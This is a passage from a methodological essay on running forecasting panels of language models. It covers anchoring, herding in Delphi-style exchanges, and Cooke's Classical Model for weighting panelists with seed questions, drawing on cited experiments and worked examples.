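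The evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed but more favourable. Reasoning models had better results. Huang, Bie and colleagues had two small models set a standard for their answer and then rethink it. The share of anchored questions fell from 35 to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B, which improved on the higher-or-lower questions and got worse on those with irrelevant numbers. Giving the models another turn to refine their answers, without these steps, made anchoring slightly worse for Llama and raised it from 40 to 48% for Qwen, so protocols that ask models to revise their answers may increase anchoring.

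Asking for several estimates in one reply seems less promising. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. In a separate experiment, four smaller models answered probability puzzles that have exact answers. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they gave a single answer, 7.8 when they gave several candidates, and 10.5 when they gave several weighted candidates. It was 0.8 when they briefly worked through the arithmetic step by step.

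Jhang also tried to stop the models copying numbers from the puzzles by having them answer on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. On puzzles stated in percentages, the share of replies that repeated a number from the text fell from 31% to under 2%. But the average error rose by nearly 7 points.

### Designing the protocol

Since no prompt reliably removes an anchor, it is better to keep unwanted numbers out of the model's context. Each panelist's first estimate should come from a fresh context that contains no earlier answers, its own or another panelist's. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic and colleagues ran 192,000 evaluations and found that merely listing a previous score among the background details pulled a model's new rating towards it. Running the panel many times does not solve this problem, because an anchor in the briefing tends to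 pull every run, and therefore the median, in the same direction.

A published survey figure or market price belongs in the briefing only if the analyst wants the panel to use it as evidence. The briefing should then state who produced the figure, when and how, because models respond to the description of a source as well as to its number. The analyst can also measure the figure's influence by varying it. For the 25% baseline in the study of malicious software, the analyst could rerun the panel once with 15% and once with 35%, then calculate the index. If the estimates differ between the two runs by almost the whole 20 points, the panel is adding little to the baseline.

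When a prompt contains several items, their order matters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that three models chose the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. In paired comparisons, 30 to 66% of their choices depended on which item came first. A warning considerably reduced the preference for the first answer, but randomising the order across runs is safer. This applies equally to the evidence in a briefing and the arguments in a mediator's summary. The IDEA protocol's rule of asking for the bounds before the best guess may matter less for models. On Jhang's puzzles, it made no detectable difference whether four models gave their main estimate before or after a list of candidates, although that is not quite the same procedure.

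Asking related questions in separate contexts prevents one answer from anchoring the next, but it allows the answers to contradict each other. Jhang asked models for the probability of a statement and of the same statement with an added condition, which can never be more likely. In separate conversations, gpt-oss-120b rated the longer statement 9.6 points more likely on average, and Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points more likely. Neither model made this error on average when the questions appeared together. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models did not make it on average even when Jhang asked the questions separately.

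When exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, as with three date ranges for an AI milestone, the analyst can ask about each outcome separately and then scale the answers to add up to 100%. In Jhang's test with four smaller models, this gave an average error of 7.0 points. Asking for all three together and requiring them to add up to 100% gave 8.7. Asking together without that requirement and rescaling afterwards gave 7.4, which was not significantly different from asking separately. For questions that don't form such a set, a reasonable compromise is to collect separate estimates first, then show each panelist its own answers together and let it fix any contradictions.

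These steps can't remove an anchor the model learned in training. A model trained on many reports of a well-known survey of AI researchers may start near the survey's median even when the briefing never mentions it. The researcher can't run the same model with a different number in its training data, so the usual index can't measure the effect. Comparing models trained before and after the survey's publication would help a little, but the newer models would differ in many other ways. Telling the model to forget the survey probably won't be enough, since a similar instruction only partly worked in Li and colleagues' test of simulated ignorance.

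Learning a survey's figure does not necessarily make a model's forecasts worse, because the survey may be informative. But if an analyst averages the model panel's forecast with the survey's as though the two were independent, the survey's errors may enter the result twice.

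## Does showing models one another's forecasts improve them?

In the second round of a Delphi study, each panelist's prompt includes the other panelists' forecasts. If the prompt also includes their reasons, a panelist that missed a fact or misread the question may be able to correct its estimate. But the panelists may also herd toward one another's forecasts, which can leave the average as wrong as before while making the panel look much more certain.

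### Mixed and identical groups

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reports the most direct test on forecasts. It used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and forecast again. The second prompt asked whether the others' arguments were convincing and told the models not to feel obliged to change their forecasts. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

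Mixed groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and other groups had three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm also varied the background information. For each question, Gemini condensed comments by Metaculus forecasters into three pieces. On a question about US jobless claims, for example, one piece gave the recent figures, another described the wider labour market, and the third broke the figures down by state. In the "shared" condition every model got all three pieces, and in the "divided" condition each model got a different one.

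| Group | Background | Log loss before exchange | Log loss after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Identical models | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Identical models | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

A fall of 0.020 means the mixed groups gave the actual outcome about 2% more probability, in relative terms, after the exchange. The gain was about the same with divided information, but it varied twice as much from question to question. With 202 questions, the divided-information test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.047 or more.

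Schneider and Schramm did not correct for running four tests. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, which gives 0.0125. The one significant result narrowly misses this stricter threshold, as does the same comparison in Brier scores (p = 0.014). I therefore consider the gain for mixed groups plausible but unproven.

The contrast between the groups is somewhat stronger evidence. With shared information, mixed groups' log loss improved by 0.020 and identical groups' got worse by the same amount. If the two changes are independent, they differ by about 2.5 standard errors. But nearly all of the identical groups' decline came from Gemini, so the problem may be how one model responds to its own arguments. Gemini's log loss rose by 0.052, while GPT-5's rose by 0.009 and Claude's fell by 0.002. None of these three changes was significant, and each rests on fewer than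 70 questions.

No group in the experiment reconsidered its forecasts without seeing those of other models. The groups of identical models partly serve as a substitute, since they also reconsidered their forecasts and did not improve. Leakage is harder to rule out, even though the models' stated training cut-offs preceded the questions. If one model had learned an outcome in training, the other two would have seen its well-informed forecast, and only mixed groups would have improved as a result.

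### Information that did not help

Schneider and Schramm expected divided groups to gain more, because their members had different facts to exchange. When that didn't happen, they checked whether the background had improved the first forecasts. In the mixed groups, having all three pieces lowered log loss by 0.038 compared with having none, and having one piece lowered it by 0.025. Neither effect was significant (p = 0.33 and 0.48). For identical models, both effects were below 0.01.

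The experiment can't show whether models are good at pooling information, because sharing the facts could not help much if the facts had little value. It also doesn't show that the facts were useless. The estimated benefit of having all three pieces has a standard error of 0.039, so the true benefit could be as large as 0.11, more than five times the gain from the exchange.

The models in mixed groups with shared information all had the same background information, so the groups can't have gained by pooling it. If their gain is real, it must have come from differences in how the models reasoned or in what they had learned in training.

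### Why identical models may gain nothing

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect no gain from identical models. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and then sees the answer of an identical copy, which is right 60% of the time. If that answer counts for a quarter of the model's new belief, the belief rises to 70% when the copy is right and falls to 45% when it is wrong. The average is

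0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

The exchange changes individual beliefs but, on average, brings them no closer to the truth. The theorem extends this to any number of rounds if each model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it hears from.

Other theorems show that exchange can help when that condition fails or when messages contain more than a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a result by Hu and colleagues that exchange beats majority voting if some responses are strongly consistent with the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that exchange helps on average if models weight one another's answers by confidence and that confidence correlates with correctness.

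That last condition is hard to meet. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of a small model with copies correcting their own answers alone. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model working alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but after debate the gap was only 1.4 points. A Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence on hard arithmetic problems while getting 14.4% of them right. Weighting answers by confidence scores like these would achieve very little.

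### How far panels converge

In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, the mediator's summary removed about four fifths of the difference between personas. The difference between base models hardly changed, falling from 4.8 percentage points to 4.4. The GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels ran separately, without access to each other's estimates, so this result doesn't show that different base models resist herding.

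The human experts also converged, but their forecasts started and remained further apart. The table gives Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the numerical spread within each panel.

| Panel | First round | Second round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

GPT-5.1's panelists already agreed almost completely, so its small fall is not a sign of independence. About half of Opus's written reasons over the two rounds mentioned the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons, although the experts also moved towards the average. There was no feedback to mention in the first round, so nearly all of Opus's second-round reasons must have mentioned the average or feedback.

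The final spread understates uncertainty because panelists can converge without becoming more accurate. For example, if five panelists estimate 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%, the mediator reports a mean of 30%. If each then moves four fifths of the way to the mean, about as far as the personas moved, the second-round estimates are 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32%. The range shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the mean is still 30%. If the true value is 45%, the mean is 15 points too low in both rounds.

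The first-round spread is a better signal because no panelist has seen the others' answers yet. It is still likely to be too narrow when all the panelists share a base model. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues found less variation among simulated experts than among human experts, even though the simulated experts never exchanged estimates.

Evidence from medicine supports using first-round agreement. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), agreement among models before they consulted one another helped to identify which answers to medical questions were right. After consultation, agreement was almost always high and was little help in identifying wrong answers. The models had moved towards the majority whether or not it was correct, and accuracy had not improved.

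### Persuasion or conformity?

Convergence would be welcome if it came from good arguments. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested this by asking seven models from seven companies to judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models judged each piece alone, then judged it again after seeing the other six verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning.

Among the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% switched to the majority verdict the model had been shown. At least one model had dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors before the exchange, but by the third exchange no model dissented on any of them.

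Shu then varied what the models saw before their second verdict.

| What the models saw | Share of the rise in unanimity it reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other models | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Most of the convergence occurred even when the models only reconsidered their answers. Random verdicts also had a strong influence, and 89.5% of the changes in that condition followed the random majority. Adding reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points. Any test of discussion among models therefore needs a control group that reconsiders its answers without discussion.

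These figures probably overstate how much a forecasting panel would converge. The judges included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and they gave yes-or-no verdicts, which can't shift partway as a probability can. Shu also had to drop any piece of code for which a model gave an unreadable reply. The dropped pieces were mostly contested ones, so the rest were easier to agree on. Still, the panel converged despite having seven different base models, so mixing models is not enough to prevent herding.

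Tests on logic problems gave similar results. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that began in a correct majority almost always ended with the right answer, but models were less able to correct themselves when the majority was wrong. Models that give in to a majority may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that those that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer.

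Having models answer in sequence is riskier still. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) simulated large populations of listeners who recommended songs one after another, based on their titles and lyrics. In all 13 models tested, showing listeners the running totals of earlier recommendations shifted their choices away from those of listeners who chose independently. The average shift was about nine times as large as in a well-known human experiment, or four times as large when the songs were listed from most to least popular. Models that reason at length were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted this way.

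The comparison with people is loose, because the human participants heard real music and the researchers counted downloads. Other experiments have found less herding in models than in people. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. But the song experiment is still a good argument for keeping Delphi's private first round. For every model, when the first 30 listeners' choices were visible in a sorted list, those choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

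### Exchanging reasons without numbers

If seeing one another's numbers causes much of the herding, a panel could exchange only its reasons. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called InfoDelphi. It gives all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini the same half of the documents about a question and divides the rest among them, so that each copy has some evidence of its own. The copies forecast, exchange arguments and the documents those arguments cite, and forecast again without seeing one another's probabilities.

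Li and colleagues tested variations on 250 resolved questions from Polymarket. These are the Brier scores before any final correction.

| Documents | What the models exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All models read everything | Numbers and reasons | 0.1815 |
| All models read everything | Reasons only | 0.1649 |
| Partly divided | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| Partly divided | Numbers only | 0.1687 |
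| Partly divided | Reasons only | 0.1647 |

With divided documents, exchanging reasons improved the score by only 0.005, which was not significant. This fits Schneider and Schramm's finding that identical models gain little from an exchange. The ordinary debate in the first row was the clearest failure, doing worse than always forecasting the share of questions that resolved yes (0.1782). One exchange in that set-up removed about three quarters of the disagreement among the models.

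Hiding the models' numerical forecasts from one another reversed almost all of the loss in accuracy on these questions, even when every model read the same documents. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents among the models gave a further significant improvement, from 0.2426 to 0.2212. Both changes seem worth making, though hiding the forecasts is much easier.

Part of InfoDelphi's advantage over ordinary debate may come from better calibration. The model tended to give "yes" too high a probability, so Li and colleagues pulled the final forecasts towards 30%. When they applied the same correction to ordinary debate, its score improved to 0.1650, compared with 0.1575 for InfoDelphi, and the remaining gap was not significant on either set of questions.

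In one case, the exchange worked as intended. The question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during a television appearance. Two copies answered 68% and 72%, because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third answered 22%, arguing that any particular word is unlikely in a short appearance. After exchanging reasons, they answered 28%, 24% and 23%. She did not say the word. The ordinary debate on the same question ended at 68%.

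The lone Opus panelist in the ransom study was also right, but it abandoned its forecast after reading a summary that contained the others' forecasts but no argument about the payment rate. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a mediator should pass on arguments as well as numbers.

Good arguments can't supply missing evidence, however. When InfoDelphi forecast whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a deadline, no document mentioned a possible trade. The three copies first put the probability at 18%, 18% and 27%, then lowered it to 12%, 14% and 14% after exchanging arguments, but he was traded.

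### Testing the steps of IDEA

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole IDEA protocol with models one step at a time. The closest evidence on its second round is mostly discouraging. Murray and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a second round in their early trials, and InfoDelphi's gain from exchange was too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups are the exception. A larger study should test them again, with a control group that reconsiders its forecasts without seeing anyone else's.

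An analyst can also use disagreement without asking the panelists to resolve it. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents research a question and forecast independently. A supervisor model then looks for where their reasoning conflicts and searches for facts that could settle the conflicts, such as a historical frequency. The agents never see one another's forecasts, so they can't herd, but the supervisor might still favour the majority.

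Li and colleagues tested a version of this design with ten agents and a supervisor. It scored 0.1897, slightly worse than ordinary debate. But every system they compared had to work from a fixed set of documents, so the supervisor could not run the extra searches that are the main point of the design.

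## Can seed questions show which models deserve more weight?

In the ransomware study, Opus 4.1 expected 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1, and neither the models' reasons nor a second round showed which to believe. An analyst could average the two estimates, or check how well each model estimates quantities whose true values the analyst already knows. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the standard way to weight human experts by their performance on such estimates.

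### How the Classical Model sets weights

For every seed question, each panelist estimates the three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the number line into four bins. If the panelist is well calibrated, the truth lands in the bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, so the expected counts over 20 seeds are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The formulas appear in full in a recent paper by Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A statistic measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

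T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seeds, sₖ is the share of true values that landed in bin k, and pₖ is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing to T. The calibration score is the p-value of T, the probability that a perfectly calibrated panelist would get a T at least this large by chance. With four bins, it comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

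Suppose panelist A's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so

T = 40 × (2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)) ≈ 12.4

and the calibration score is about 0.006. A's 90% ranges missed eight true values when they should have missed about two. Panelist B's counts are exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a T of 0 and the highest possible score, 1.

B could have achieved this with very wide ranges, so the Classical Model also rewards narrow ones. For each seed, the analyst builds a scale from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave, stretches it to include the truth if necessary, and adds 10% at each end. The information score is the average over all seeds of

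Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the scale that bin k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the values 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while 20, 50 and 80 score only 0.23. If A's ranges are always as narrow as the first set and B's always as wide as the second, the weights come out as follows.

| Panelist | Counts in the four bins | T | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
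| A, narrow ranges | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 3% |
| B, wide ranges | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 97% |

A panelist's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but a panelist whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst scores the weighted panel on the same seeds, as if it were one more expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the panel the highest product. This usually leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by much less.

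### The record with human experts

In the best-known early comparison, by Cooke and Goossens, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the test favoured performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and used performance weighting's own measure of success.

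A fairer test sets the weights using some seed questions and checks them on others. Colson and Cooke (2017) review such tests in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they repeated the test with 40.

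Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weights, and they illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, another puts it at 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the analyst weights the experts by how probable they made these results, they get equal weight and the panel's probability of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert's weight rises to four fifths, and the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse when a head is left out, so the panel looks worse than it is whichever toss is omitted. The objection is correct, but the example also shows that a single observation can change the weights a lot.

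Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seeds, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur with a probability of about two in ten million.

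The advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration was a little worse with performance weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The measure of success was still the method's own product of calibration and information, but Cooke and colleagues also looked at plain accuracy. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times the performance-weighted panel's error, and 1.46 times the error of a panel that averaged whole distributions with equal weights. Weighting by itself therefore reduced errors by about 12%, though this comparison seems to have used the same seed questions to set and test the weights.

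Performance weights make sense only if experts differ in skill. To check this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed among the members of a panel a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had higher average calibration than 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences are entirely noise in about a fifth of panels. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others across a set of seeds. It is weaker evidence about the target questions, and Cooke and colleagues accept that the benefit might not carry over if something peculiar to the seeds caused the differences.

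Results from outside Cooke's database are less clear. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared the two kinds of weight on forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. For deaths, performance weights improved the forecasts from a panel of computer models but worsened those from a panel of human forecasters. A different way of filling in missing forecasts reversed both effects.

### Unstable weights

Critics also object that the weights depend too much on which seeds the analyst chooses. The three-expert panel in the study by Williams and colleagues is an extreme example. With all ten seeds, the experts' weights were 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Without four of the seeds, they would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, giving the first expert the most influence instead of none. The experts had to answer those four as a number of people out of 100,000 and the other six as percentages, and the first expert may simply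 have struggled with the unfamiliar scale.

Bigger panels have the same problem. Cooke and colleagues describe an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds, and eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights an analyst might use.

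More seed questions would help, but the number needed is large. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. No human panel would answer that many questions, but a language model could in an afternoon, so with models the limit is the supply of good questions.

Another criticism is that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so panelists can sometimes gain by misreporting what they believe. The score only counts how many true answers fall in each bin of a panelist's ranges. Someone who has given 18 very safe ranges could deliberately give two absurd ones and get nearly perfect counts. Colson and Cooke reply that, with the cut-off, honest reporting is the best strategy in the long run. They add that scoring each question separately is also flawed, because a forecaster who gives every coin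 toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times out of 100 or every time. That is true, but a rival who noticed that the coin always landed heads would get a much better total. The criticism matters less for a language model that doesn't know how the analyst will score it, although a company that enters its model in a competition still has an incentive to game the rules.

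### Seeds with a common cause

The calibration score treats every seed as a separate piece of evidence, and Calleo examined what happens when seeds are related. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If violence rose around the world that year for a reason nobody foresaw, many of the eight answers would land in the upper bins, and the score would penalize experts several times for the same surprise.

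In Calleo's simulations, this made perfectly calibrated experts look badly calibrated. With 100 strongly related seeds, 68% of these experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Those 100 seeds provided about as much information as 13 independent ones. Calleo calls the ratio of the first number to the second the design effect, and the simplest correction divides T by it.

If the design effect in the worked example is 2, panelist A's 20 seeds count as only 10 independent seeds. A's T falls from 12.4 to 6.2, and A's calibration score rises from 0.006 to about 0.10. B's T is still 0. A's weight rises from 3% to 34%, although neither panelist has changed an answer.

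Calleo estimated the design effect in three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Their 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These estimates are rough, because under other reasonable assumptions about how closely the seeds are related, the 21 seeds in the first study could be equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15. We can't tell from the answers which assumptions are right, because if the true values are mostly higher than an expert predicted, the cause could be the expert's bias or one unusual year.

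The correction makes the scores more meaningful but does not seem to make the panel's forecasts more accurate. On new questions in the simulations, corrected weights did about as well as uncorrected ones or slightly worse, because the experts who got overly harsh scores mostly deserved low ones. The cut-off mattered much more. Performance weights reduced errors by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights when there was no cut-off, but gained little or nothing when there was one, because one or two experts then got almost all the weight. Although the experts were simulated, this result is a good reason to spread the weight more widely than the Classical Model normally does.

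Seeds about AI progress probably have a common cause too. None of the studies of dependent seeds has looked at AI, so this is an inference from benchmark scores. A model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. The figure was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number per model predicts its scores well. It mentions a second, smaller pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

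Suppose an analyst asks a panel in January for the best score on each of 20 benchmarks at the end of the year. If AI improves faster than the panelists expect, most of the 20 answers will fall in the upper bins. The analyst may then have only three or four independent pieces of evidence that the panel is too cautious, rather than 20. The benchmark studies don't show the exact number, because they compare models with one another instead of measuring whether a panelist's errors are correlated across questions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of at least 0.25, Calleo's formula implies that no number of seeds can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven.

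The test by Lorenz and Fritz has this structure, since its 73 success rates come from only three benchmarks, and 95% of the individual task results behind them come from CyberGym. It is a reasonable test of whether a panel can fill gaps in a table, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much weight each model deserves. Seed questions about chip sales, court rulings and electricity use would have more varied causes, but they would be further from the target.

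### Overconfident models

Another problem in the Classical Model is that language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The ranges contained the truth 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% ranges contained the truth 65% of the time on average.

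Human experts are often poorly calibrated too, and Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. But when every member of a panel is very overconfident, the weights are almost arbitrary. Suppose a model's 90% ranges contain 9 of 20 true values, which is about the best rate that Hobor and colleagues observed. Its calibration score is at most about 0.00001. A model whose ranges contain 8 of 20 scores about a tenth as much. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first model gets about ten times the weight of the second because of one seed question.

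It seems better to use the seeds to correct the models' ranges first. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction. For each question in a practice set, they divided the model's error by the width of its range. They found the multiple of the width that would have covered 95% of the errors, and applied it to new questions. If the multiple is 1.8 and the model gives a best guess of 40 with a range of 35 to 45, the new range is 40 ± 18, or 22 to 58. In most cases, this brought the share of true answers inside the ranges close to 95%.

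Correcting the ranges also takes fewer questions than ranking the models. Hobor and colleagues treated 15 practice questions as the minimum, far below Bolger and Rowe's 1,546 judgments. But the analyst should not score a model's ranges on the same questions used to widen them.

### Weighting models by their exam results

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested weighted panels of language models directly. They call their method Cooke weighting, but it does not use Cooke's calibration or information score. Each model gives a probability to every answer of a multiple-choice question, and its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The weight is proportional to

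exp(average log score on the seeds)

with a separate weight for each exam subject. This is a proper scoring rule, and it can be much gentler than Cooke's. Two models with average log losses of 0.3 and 0.6 would get 57% and 43% of the weight. The weights in the experiments may have been sharper than that, however, because Zheng and Zhang describe most of the weight as going to the strongest models.

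They used a fifth of the questions from MMLU and from its harder version, MMLU-Pro, as seeds and the rest as targets. One panel had three leading models, and a mixed panel added four weaker ones.

| Panel | Exam | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, log-score weights | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | MMLU | 93.9% | 94.0% | 0.2 |
| Three leading models | MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 |
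| Seven mixed models | MMLU | 92.1% | 94.3% | 2.2 |
| Seven mixed models | MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 87.8% | 4.0 |

The weights helped more in the mixed panel, as one would expect. The two-point gain among the leading models probably also reflects unequal ability, since GPT-5.4 scored only 73.6% on MMLU-Pro in this set-up while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8%. Claude alone was about as accurate on that exam as either weighted panel, but the weighted panels gave better probabilities, with log losses of 0.485 and 0.558 compared with about 0.60 for Claude.

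Weighting helped most when some panelists gave poor answers. In one test, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial panelists to the three leading models. The five were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong in economics. Accuracy on economics questions was 67.4% with equal weights, 84.7% with one weight per panelist, and 88.9% with a separate weight for each subject. Real models rarely have such clear-cut weaknesses, but the test shows that seed questions can limit the harm from a panelist that is badly wrong in one subject.

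Separate weights for each subject need more seed questions than a single weight per model. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, separate weights gave 85.9% accuracy with five seeds per subject and 87.4% with fifty. A single weight per model gave 86.5% with five seeds and hardly improved with more. An analyst with a couple of dozen seeds about AI should therefore probably give each model one overall weight rather than separate weights for capabilities, regulation and accidents.

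Researchers may be able to set weights even without known answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a statistical method that infers each model's reliability from the pattern of answers across the panel. Its weights added 5.5 percentage points of accuracy and performed about as well as weights fitted with the right answers. But the combined answers were overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% and an accuracy of 76.9%. The method also seems risky for long-range forecasts about AI, where models trained on the same texts may agree because they share a mistake.

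All of these results come from exam questions. Each forecasting seed question provides much less evidence about a model's skill, because a wrong exam answer is clear evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge, while a single wrong forecast is not. The leading systems on ForecastBench have answered hundreds of questions, and the results still can't reliably separate them from superforecasters.

Metaculus came closer to a real test when it picked its team of ten bots by their results on 198 other questions. This is a crude form of performance weighting that gives ten bots full weight and the rest none. The team almost matched the professionals, but this result alone doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

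### What makes a good seed for a model

A seed question for a human expert only has to have an answer the expert doesn't know. Language models have read so much that the answer has to become known after their training data ends. For a panel of models, that means after the latest cut-off among them. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports published cut-offs of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek gives no date. In December 2026, a panel of the first three can use only seeds whose answers became known in about the last six months.

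Developers don't guarantee their models' stated cut-off dates, so a margin is sensible. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) used questions that closed at least 19 months after every model's stated cut-off, but a margin that wide excludes the newest models. The short window also makes the common-cause problem worse, because all the seed questions come from the same period of AI progress. Calleo's main suggestion for telling bias from an unusual year is to compare results over several periods, but a new model doesn't have results from several periods.

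If the model can search the web, the answer must not be online either, and date filters don't reliably hide it. Unpublished measurements avoid both problems. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for completed but unpublished experiments, since these are new even to specialists. For AI, such seeds might include a developer's unreleased test results or incident reports that a regulator hasn't yet made public. Each seed works only until someone publishes the answer and a later model trains on it.

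A good seed question should also be close to the target. Williams and colleagues repeat the usual advice to prefer questions from the same field over those from neighbouring fields, and predictions over past facts. They couldn't fully follow it because their targets concerned a new diagnostic test, and the only data on its performance came from work in which their own experts had taken part. They had to ask about existing diagnostic methods instead. An analyst who wants forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet faces much the same problem.

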